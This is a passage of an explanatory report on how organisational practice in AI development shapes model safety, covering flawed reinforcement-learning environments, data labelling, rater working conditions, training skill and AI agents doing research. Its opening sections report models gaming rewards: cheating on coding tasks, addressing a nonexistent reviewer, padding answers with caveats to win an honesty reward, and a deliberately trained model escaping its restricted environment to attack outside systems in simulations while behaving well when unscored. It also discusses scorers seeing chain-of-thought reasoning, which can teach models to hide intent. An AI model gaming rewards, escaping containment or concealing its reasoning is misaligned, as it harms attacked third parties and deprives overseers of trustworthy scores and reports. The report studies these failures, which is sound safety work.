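where p is the share of attempts that use the trick. When one attempt in 1,000 uses it, the push is about 250 times weaker than when half of them do. The trick therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and someone who reads a few dozen early attempts will probably see nothing wrong.

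Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Reward Hacking*, the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no legitimate solution, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating.

### Three lost days and a month's freeze

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of recent misbehaviour by their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

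In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun to address one even in tasks that didn't. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The developers wanted honesty, but caveats could earn the reward too, much as CarCorp wanted good leads but settled for a credit score. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it picked up these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. Exploiting a reward raises the score, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem, and someone had to read what the model wrote and notice that it was odd.

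By the spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and unfixed flaws accumulated. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use. The faults included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the figure is not the share that a model could cheat in. Anthropic also admits that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

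All of this is Anthropic's own account of its work, which it published after its models had broken into outside systems during badly configured tests. The company has an interest in showing that it was already dealing with the problem, but the account also contains admissions it would have little reason to invent.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus series on 80 of the company's real environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to cheat in them, and the behaviour spread beyond them. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get a better score. Before this training, the model never made such an attack. The trained model behaved well when a task had no obvious scorer, so ordinary tests of its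 behaviour gave little warning.

The experiment connects flaws in real company environments to dangerous behaviour, which supports the last steps of the causal chain from organisation to failure. But the researchers chose only hackable environments, whereas Anthropic flagged just over a tenth of its normal mix as hackable. Several of Anthropic's public models, which had been through the company's usual training, misbehaved less in the same simulations. Qi and colleagues therefore conclude only that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents.

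### Scoring code with access to the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to cheat. If the program that scores the model during training also has access to this reasoning, training may favour reasoning that scores well, and the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to prevent this. In December 2025, it added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its tests, saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

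Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) collects cases from Anthropic's system cards and risk reports in which the practice failed. The largest comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training. In Opus 4, a still earlier model, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the CoT at all.

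Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in its environment software and says messy code had built up over time. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, speculates that the leak happened because many groups were writing environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for checking that none had.

Redwood also estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. Arithmetic supports the first estimate, because if 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including a faulty episode. A better check for that error would be to change only the reasoning in an episode, run the scorer again and see whether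 the score changes. But even a person reading 100 faulty episodes would miss the error if nobody had told them that the scorer should not receive the reasoning, which is a real possibility after the confusion over Opus 4.

It is unclear how much these errors changed the models. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mostly for reasons other than these errors. Redwood says OpenAI appears to have avoided the problem, and has heard that people there keep working to prevent it. If that is right, a company working at a similar scale could have avoided it.

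### Skill, review or volume

Flawed environments could reach training because the people who write them lack skill, because nobody checks the work properly, or because there is simply too much of it. A rough formula keeps these apart:

flawed environments in training = N × d × (1 − c)

N is the number of environments that staff write, d is the share with a flaw, and c is the share of flawed ones that reviewers catch and remove. More skilled staff would lower d, and better review would raise c. A larger N can lower c when reviewers have to hurry.

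Anthropic's figure of over 10% could result from either careful authors with no review or careless authors with good review. Suppose staff write 1,000 environments. If 100 are flawed and nobody reviews them, 10% of the environments used in training are flawed. If 500 are flawed and reviewers remove 444 of those, 56 of the remaining 556 are flawed, which is also about 10%.

Anthropic attributes what happened in spring 2026 to volume, which fits the growing backlog. But the company controlled the volume, and could have stopped all changes sooner than April. The evidence for weak review is stronger, because Anthropic repeatedly exposed its models' reasoning and a simple check would probably have found the largest error. There is least evidence about skill. Reviewers who dismissed correct warnings may not have recognised the flaws, may have had too many warnings to read, or may have stopped believing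 warnings after so many false alarms. The last explanation is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it wants to make its monitors more precise. Comparing the flaw rates of experienced and inexperienced authors would help settle the question, but Anthropic has published no such comparison. The freeze cannot settle it either, because it stopped new work, gave authors time for repairs and replaced the review process all at once.

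The share of flawed environments also depends on the model. If no current model can find a loophole in a scorer, the loophole is harmless until a more capable model trains on that scorer. In an assessment of its security incidents in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. An environment that passed a competent review last year may therefore need another review, even if nobody has changed it.

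## Collecting and labelling data

Once a team has decided what its model should predict, it needs examples to train and test the model on. For the fruit checkout, these are photographs, each with a label naming the fruit. Training treats the labels as correct, so the model tends to reproduce the mistakes and gaps in the data.

Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, asked 19 practitioners from 13 organisations to set out, step by step, how they would build a dataset for a real product, such as translation software or a system for spotting defects in phones. No two practitioners had the same method, and all said they kept going back to redo earlier steps.

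### What to collect and what to drop

The right data depend on where people will use the model. One participant, who had built a product classifier for a supermarket robot, said he had to understand the shops first because each one arranges its shelves differently. Another warned against collecting whatever is plentiful. More text usually makes a better language model, but a model trained on Korea's busiest web forum would probably learn the forum's insults and sexist comments.

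Several participants thought that deleting bad data could help more than collecting new data, but data that look bad may be accurate. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes eye-disease models that developers had trained on clean images to get high scores. In use, the models failed on images with small specks of dust. The fruit checkout's blurred photographs are likewise accurate, unlike a lemon labelled as a lime.

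Some events leave no record. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, a product owner who works with vehicle crash data explained that the most severe crashes destroy the hardware that records them. The team could study 10,000 crashes and think it understood them, yet lack the most important 10%, which by this person's estimate include 95% of the fatal accidents. Collecting for longer would not help, because new severe crashes would go unrecorded too.

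Teams sometimes fill gaps in their data with artificial examples. Another participant in that study pointed out that artificial data generated from a few real examples all resemble those examples, so the dataset grows without covering the difficult cases in between. A third trusted artificial data more than real data for judging distances outdoors, because the real measurements were unreliable. A team therefore needs to know what is wrong with its real data to judge whether artificial data will help.

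### Labelling instructions and disagreements

Suppose the supermarket pays people to label 5,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show fruit in plastic bags. Labellers must choose "unclear" if they cannot see the fruit properly, but the instructions do not mention bags. Half the labellers mark bagged fruit as unclear, while the other half name the fruit. Two people label each photograph, and the team keeps it only if both name the same fruit. The team therefore keeps nearly all the 4,000 photographs without bags, but only about 250 of those with bags (½ × ½ × 1,000). Bagged fruit falls from 20% of the data to about 6%, though nobody decided to remove it. If the team takes its test photographs from what is left, any resulting errors on bagged fruit will barely lower the model's score.

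The team could instead tell everyone to mark bagged fruit as unclear. The labellers would agree perfectly, but the model would have no bagged fruit to train on. A data manager told Cha and colleagues that precise rules for ambiguous cases make labels more consistent, but can make them less valid when they impose one answer on a matter of opinion. The man who built the supermarket classifier had reduced the number of label types to speed up the work, which made the labels less valid. Labellers also find cases that the instructions do not cover, and the team has to add rules for these without contradicting the labels it already has.

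*Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) studied labelling teams that included subject experts and found that they designed their labels in three ways: principled, iterative and improvisational.

Other teams take their labels from past decisions. One practitioner told Sambasivan and colleagues that insurers had wrongly accepted or rejected 10% to 15% of the claims in the data, and that nobody could go back and correct them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that judges every claim correctly will score only 90% against them, while a model that copies every decision, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

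People cannot check every label in a large dataset, so some teams use a model to help. An engineer in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* worked with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and said no script could detect a misplaced lane marking. The engineer's team trained a first model on all the labels, then rechecked the sequences where the model's error was unusually high. This method catches isolated mistakes because most other labels contradict them. If the labellers made the same mistake everywhere, the model would learn that mistake and its error would not be unusually high.

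### What experienced data workers know

*Unlocking the Tacit Knowledge of Data Work in Machine Learning* (2023) also reports interviews with 19 practitioners, probably the same 19, since the subject is the same too. It identifies three themes in their tacit knowledge: data depend on their context, data can't be separated from the people who work on them, and building good data requires understanding models. The interviews by Cha and colleagues contain examples of all three.

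Someone who knows about fashion can tell in advance whether "casual" and "minimal" are distinct enough to be separate labels. A good manager of labellers knows how much work each labeller can do well. One participant found that written guidelines did not convey how to work through an item, so he recommended showing labellers a recording of where his own attention went. Their labels became more consistent, and they began to report similar problem cases. One engineer said that experienced people have "gut feelings" about how training will go and where a model will make mistakes. He once went through his images one by one before deciding which to use for testing.

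Much of this stays unwritten because, as *Unlocking the Tacit Knowledge of Data Work in Machine Learning* points out, most data workflows are one-off and transfer badly to other projects. A team therefore gains little by describing one in detail. Collins would call this relational knowledge, since people could write it down if they had a reason to. The gut feelings are harder to record because people cannot fully explain them. The builder of the supermarket classifier had only "glimpses" of when more data would help, and wished he knew how improving the data affected a model's performance.

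Cha and colleagues recorded what practitioners believe about their intuition but did not test whether that intuition was right. An engineer who chooses test images by hand may include rare cases that a random selection would miss, but may also leave out the same cases they overlooked last time. A good score would then reinforce their mistaken impression.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues use the term data cascade for compounding problems that begin with a fault in the data and cause harm later on. In 2020 they interviewed 53 practitioners who worked in, or mainly on projects in, India (23), the United States (16), and East and West African countries (14). All worked on applications that could seriously affect people or other living things, such as cancer detection, credit and wildlife conservation. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced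 two or more in a single project. The researchers identified four triggers, and some participants reported more than one:

| Trigger | Share of participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world changes or differs from the data | 54.7% | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Developers know too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching in the wrong places |
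| Developers and their partners have conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations document data poorly | 20.8% | Collaborators change the data format, and a robotics team loses four months of data |

The study is better evidence of how cascades happen than of how often they happen. The 92% is the share of interviewees who reported a cascade, not the share of AI projects that had one. The definition of a cascade is broad enough to include wasted effort, and the interviewers asked specifically about the effects of data problems. They relied on participants' own accounts because the pandemic prevented them from watching people work.

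A team in India deployed a model trained to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers told the team the predicted places were wrong. The two groups investigated together and found most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were already short of resources, so following the model could have led them to patrol some areas too heavily while poachers moved to others. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not say that it happened.

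An ordinary test would probably not have revealed the fault. Suppose 20 attacks took place near a road and 80 deep in the forest, but the records include 16 of the attacks near the road and only 4 of those in the forest. Then 80% of the recorded attacks were near the road, compared with 20% of all attacks. If the team trained the model on half of these records and tested it on the other half, the model would look accurate but direct most patrols to the wrong area.

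The patrollers knew enough to spot the problem, but only did so once they saw the predictions. Developers in the study often asked people with local or professional knowledge to collect data or fix problems, but rarely involved them throughout. Some of the worst cascades took two or three years to appear. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that early action can often prevent cascades. For example, an American aquaculture team took detailed field notes during a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean environment. When a fault later appeared in the data, the team's record of when it had stopped for lunch helped it save a large part of the dataset.

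### Why data work has less prestige

The study takes its title from a healthcare practitioner in India who said that everyone wanted to do the model work. New models lead to publications and citations, which help people get jobs. Improvements to data are harder to measure, so organisations seldom reward them. University courses tend to use small, clean datasets, but 74% of the participants had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted that they were unprepared. Customers expected high accuracy but did not want to pay for good data, so some developers artificially raised their models' scores for demonstrations.

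The low status of data work also affects who does it. Developers often gave the task to nurses, patrollers or farmers who already had full-time jobs, without paying them adequately for the extra work. An Indian health worker said she earned 3,000 rupees a month however well she collected data, and she eventually lost motivation. In another project, doctors cut recordings short, which made 25% to 30% of them useless. Some field workers who received nothing extra, or a fixed sum per task, invented data. But high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data. One Indian researcher had more success by showing field workers the quality of their data as they entered it.

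Prestige is probably only part of the explanation. Conflicting incentives caused cascades for 8 of the 14 participants in the African group but only 2 of the 16 in the American group, although model work is prestigious in the United States too. The American teams mostly used existing data, whereas most of the others had to rely on field partners. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the low prestige of data work does the most damage when a team also has little money and depends on other people to collect its data.

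Status can also affect who gets blamed. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced labelling in India, argues that people who claim a model is neutral shift responsibility for its bias onto the "subjectivities" of the workers who labelled the data. In the fruit example, a manager might blame careless labellers for the missing bags, even though the team wrote the instructions and chose which photographs to keep.

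### The people who rate language models

Developers of large language models also need people to write difficult questions, compare answers and check reasoning. Much of this work goes through vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier, which recruit workers and assign them tasks.

Pay for AI trainers varies widely. According to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, the payroll company Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations. About 30% earned $15 to $20 an hour, while 6% earned more than $100. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Because these are different jobs, the gap does not show how much location alone affects pay. Workers can also earn less than the advertised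 rate. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes one company's offer of at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3.

One reason for such differences is that many vendors pay by the task. If a task pays $20 and should take 20 minutes, the rate is $60 an hour, but a rater who needs 40 minutes to check the answer properly earns only $30 an hour. Amanda Brown, a biology professor in Texas, found that tasks took far longer than the time on which the pay was based, according to World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺*. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an anonymous contractor working for a leading AI laboratory says the client drastically cut the time for each task, and that she and her colleagues received nothing for tasks that ran over. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30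 workers on these platforms, and Infobae reports that almost all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

Vendors can also make it harder for raters to learn what a developer wants. Participants in Cha and colleagues' study stressed that labellers and developers should talk often, particularly when the guidelines are changing. The contractor Bianet interviewed had little human guidance when she started, and Brown's managers rejected work without giving reasons. A rater who doesn't know why a manager rejected an answer can't tell which instruction they misunderstood. Collins found that nobody built a laser with help from a middleman, and a vendor who passes on written instructions is a similar kind of middleman.

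The reports come mostly from dissatisfied workers, and several are second-hand. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but deny breaking the law. The reports are good evidence that some raters work under severe time pressure, but they don't show how many do or whether the pressure makes their ratings worse.

### From a time limit to a model's behaviour

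A rater's choices can affect a language model through a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The developer shows raters pairs of answers, trains the reward model on their choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In a common version of this method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

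where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Rearranging gives r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)), so A gets the higher reward only if more than half of the raters choose it.

Suppose A is correct, and B is wrong but sounds more confident. Raters who check the facts choose A 95% of the time, and those who do not check choose it 30% of the time. If q is the share who check, then

p = 0.95q + 0.30(1 − q)

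The client now cuts the time for each task, and the share who check falls from 90% to 20%:

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who check the facts | 90% | 20% |
| Raters who choose the correct answer | 88.5% | 43% |
| Difference in reward, r_A − r_B | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Chance that most of five raters choose the correct answer | 99% | 37% |

After the cut, training switches from favouring correct answers to favouring wrong answers that sound confident. This happens when fewer than about 31% of raters check the facts. Hiring more raters would then make things worse, because the more raters vote, the more likely the majority is to pick the wrong answer.

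Some steps in this chain have better evidence than others. Workers have described shorter time limits and unpaid overruns, but the claim that they check less as a result is an inference. Brown's tasks took longer than the paid time, which suggests that some raters do the extra work unpaid. The final step has better support, because the experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro showed that training on preferences between answers can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. However, they were not studying hurried raters.

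Cha and colleagues report practitioners' accounts that the wording of instructions affects labels, and the underspecification experiments show that models can behave differently after a change in their data. Neither source traces an ambiguous instruction through to a failure in use. The experiment discussed under "Incentives, time pressure and staffing" varied both data quality and incentives, so it provides evidence about part of the link between ambiguous instructions and such failures.

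For a direct test, researchers would give two groups of raters the same pairs of answers, with three minutes per pair for one group and ten for the other. They would then train copies of the same language model on each group's choices, using several random seeds, and compare how often the models gave confident wrong answers. Experiments are rare in research on responsible-AI work, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and related properties. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies of practitioners. It excluded studies that involved only crowdworkers, so it cannot show how often researchers have run experiments on labellers.

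## Skill in training models, and its transfer to AI agents

Once a team has its objective and data, it has to choose the training settings, watch the run and decide what to do when something goes wrong. Much of this skill is tacit. Developers now give some of the work to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. If agents do the work well, a model's safety may depend less on what particular engineers know. But if fewer people practise the work, fewer may be able to tell when an agent has done it badly.

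### One network, 31 people

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people at Delft University of Technology to choose settings for SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. Each had two hours to make it sort photographs into ten categories as accurately as possible. Everyone used the same 13,000 training images, hardware and random seed. The researchers did not name the dataset or reveal the network's design, so nobody could rely on remembering settings that suited either.

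Participants could change 15 hyperparameters. They had to set four themselves, including the number of passes through the data. The other eleven, including the learning rate, started at common default values. Participants could watch the error as the network trained and stop runs that looked unpromising. The researchers then retrained the network ten times with each participant's final settings, using a different random seed each time, and measured its accuracy on 500 new images.

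More experienced people tended to get more accurate networks. The rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the order of experience matched the order of accuracy exactly. The 11 "experts", who had more than nine months' experience, also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Even among them, accuracy differed by up to 5 percentage points. The eight novices had no experience and mostly reported that they were guessing. (They also attributed 22% of their choices to past experience with deep learning, so they had probably misunderstood one of the answers on offer.)

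Novices tended to change the optional settings immediately, while most of the others began with the defaults. Everyone who began with the defaults ended above 50% accuracy, whereas 320 random combinations of settings averaged 41.8%. So a good part of the experts' advantage may have been knowing to leave the defaults alone at first. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and it could be written down in a few sentences.

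The experiment shows that people's choices affected accuracy, since nothing else varied. It provides weaker evidence that experience made the difference. The researchers recruited experienced people through a deep-learning course and novices through posters and emails, so the groups probably differed in other ways, such as programming skill. Their test for differences between the groups compared the spread of the scores, not how high they were. The 5-point gap between experts could also be partly luck, because the standard error of a score on 500 images is about 2 points.

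The larger limitation for safety is that the study covers one small network and measures only accuracy on familiar images. Networks that differ only in their random seed can score the same on familiar images but very differently on damaged ones, so an expert's settings might produce a more accurate network that is no more robust. Anand and colleagues published their data and code, so somebody could retrain the 31 networks and test them on damaged images.

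### Why people tune by hand

Anand and colleagues found that deep-learning researchers rarely used automatic methods to search for good settings. They suggest that the methods were still immature and needed a lot of computing. These methods also have settings of their own that someone has to tune.

The cost of each attempt matters a great deal. If a share s of all possible settings is good enough, the chance of finding at least one good combination in n random attempts is

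1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Participants in Delft tried about 15 combinations each. If one combination in ten is good, 15 random attempts have a 79% chance of finding at least one, so random search would do fairly well. A single random attempt has a 10% chance. A company training a very large model may be able to afford only one full run, and an engineer who can make a good first guess is much more valuable in that case.

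Developers experiment on smaller models, but judging which results will carry over to a large one takes skill. Google's engineers tested some choices for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on a version with 62 billion. According to HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol*, they still had to work out how to adapt the learning rate to the larger model.

### What training logs record

The best public evidence of skill at large scale comes from teams that published notes on their training runs. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 processors over about two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swap out more than 100 machines. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the team's logbook, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

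The team also had to deal with divergence, when the training error shoots up and does not come back down. It usually went back to a saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and continued. To choose which copy to use, the engineers relied on two other measurements that went wrong when the run diverged. The scaling factor that the software uses to stop very small numbers from rounding to zero dropped sharply towards zero, and the values in the network's last layer jumped in size. The team therefore restarted from points where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the last-layer values fell.

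Other attempts were less successful. The engineers switched to a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. The engineers had planned for the learning rate to rise and then decline smoothly, but they ended up making a series of changes to it by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that these changes clearly affected the error on held-back text.

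The engineers knew what tended to work without fully knowing why, much like the laser builders. PaLM's engineers had a similar problem, but noticed that their spikes in error seemed to follow particular batches of training text, so they restarted training from a point before that batch. The Japanese project described in *LLM-jp* (2024) reported that nobody had fully explained divergence and that developers basically had to deal with it by trial and error.

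Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was releasing all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook. A fast.ai forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, gives the logbook's length as 114 pages. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online guide for engineers, lists similar logs from other projects and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training.

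The log of OPT-175B's single run records that the team lowered the learning rate and the run recovered, but not what would have happened if the team had waited or gone back to a different saved copy of the model. A reader can therefore learn the remedy from the log, but not when it is unnecessary. No one trained a second OPT-175B to find out whether these changes affected how the model behaved under unusual conditions.

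Some of the work has since become routine. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that engineering problems split into seven segments, with training active for 27.8 of 29.5 days. After each restart, the team repeated some steps from the previous segment and compared hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) to confirm that the results were identical. Anyone can run this check, so the team doesn't have to rely on an engineer's feeling that a restart "looks fine." The check doesn't help a team choose which saved copy of the model to go back to after training diverges, because any copy will pass if the computer repeats the steps faithfully.

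### What written guides leave out

Guides pass on some of the general lessons. Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), for example, explains how to make fair comparisons. To test whether a deeper network is better, a team should tune the learning rate separately for each depth, because a rate that suits a shallow network may not suit a deep one. A novice could follow that instruction, but would still have to decide which rates to try and when a difference is large enough to matter.

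Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team had trained a model on about a trillion tokens before noticing that it was doing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team traced the problem to a bug that gave several processors the same random seed, and restarted the training. Readers can now check for that bug, but they would find it harder to copy the engineers' sense of how good the model should have been by then, which came from having trained the older one.

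Practitioners also learn from each other's notebooks, shareable documents that mix code with explanations. Berman (2023), in *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures*, studied 21,555 questions from online programming forums and found that people use notebooks both to learn and to coordinate their work. But Berman argues that this way of working can hide other important things, such as where the training data came from. Someone who copies a working notebook also copies its author's choices, and may not realise there were alternatives.

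### Agents with a score to improve

Developers have started to give much of this work to agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figure is Anthropic's own rating, made with its own models, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of how well Claude did the work.

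In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a task closely related to safety. Each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief, in a small language model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores and tried again. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings.

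The researchers put a lot of thought into the score. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so agents could not succeed by ignoring a difficult test. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

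For all ten kinds of behaviour, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden test. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test instead, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The researchers' decision to use several tests was therefore important to the agents' success.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The results therefore probably understate the people's skill.

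The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If every method were equally good and each measured score were off by about 2 points in either direction, the best of 150 scores would look about 5 points better than it really was, and the best of four human ideas about 2 points better. The experiment therefore mostly shows the value of being able to try again. Agents may still be better at this task, and at about $4 an hour they are certainly cheaper than people paid $150 an hour.

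In an early test on a commercial model, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training. However, the agent was working directly to raise this audit score, and the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. This is a concern because refusals fell sharply in the experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro.

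### Agents without a score

Many modelling decisions have no score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments.

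The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

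The reviewers nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on distribution shift rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left, set out to argue that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

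The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the people did. But the reviewers listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. A list of faults is explicit knowledge, but knowing which faults are fatal is much closer to what Collins calls collective knowledge, because it depends on what other researchers in the field would accept.

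Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the distribution-shift task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a real dataset. They plan further tests on newer models, which may do better.

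Both studies used the same model, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Agents did well when people had already turned the goal into several good tests, and badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good result. Choosing a model's objective, or deciding that it is safe enough to release, also requires deciding what counts as a good result, at least until someone devises good tests for it.

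### Does AI assistance weaken people's skills?

Someone still has to judge what agents produce, and people normally learn to judge such work by doing it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to model development. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and gave a random half an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The group with the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz that everyone then took without AI.

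The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. People without the assistant ran into more errors and probably learned by fixing them. Among those with the assistant, the four who simply pasted in its code averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so better learners may have asked better questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the trial's purpose relates to oversight, because people will need the skill to catch errors in what AI produces.

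Larger trials have used simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had people solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant for the last three problems. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who had solved few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by having the AI solve them. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers used a test beforehand to avoid this bias, and the figures were 71% and 77%. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

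AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test they took without it straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most used the AI to get explanations. The few who had it write for them did not keep their advantage. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If the same is true of AI developers, agents could make today's experts better while doing little for the people who should eventually replace them.

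Two other studies fit this pattern, though neither shows what causes it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more on logic puzzles when it cost them less to ask, and those who asked did worse after researchers took it away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Most users improved more slowly when their practice records showed a pattern that the study associates with relying on AI, but those linked to elite competition teams did not.

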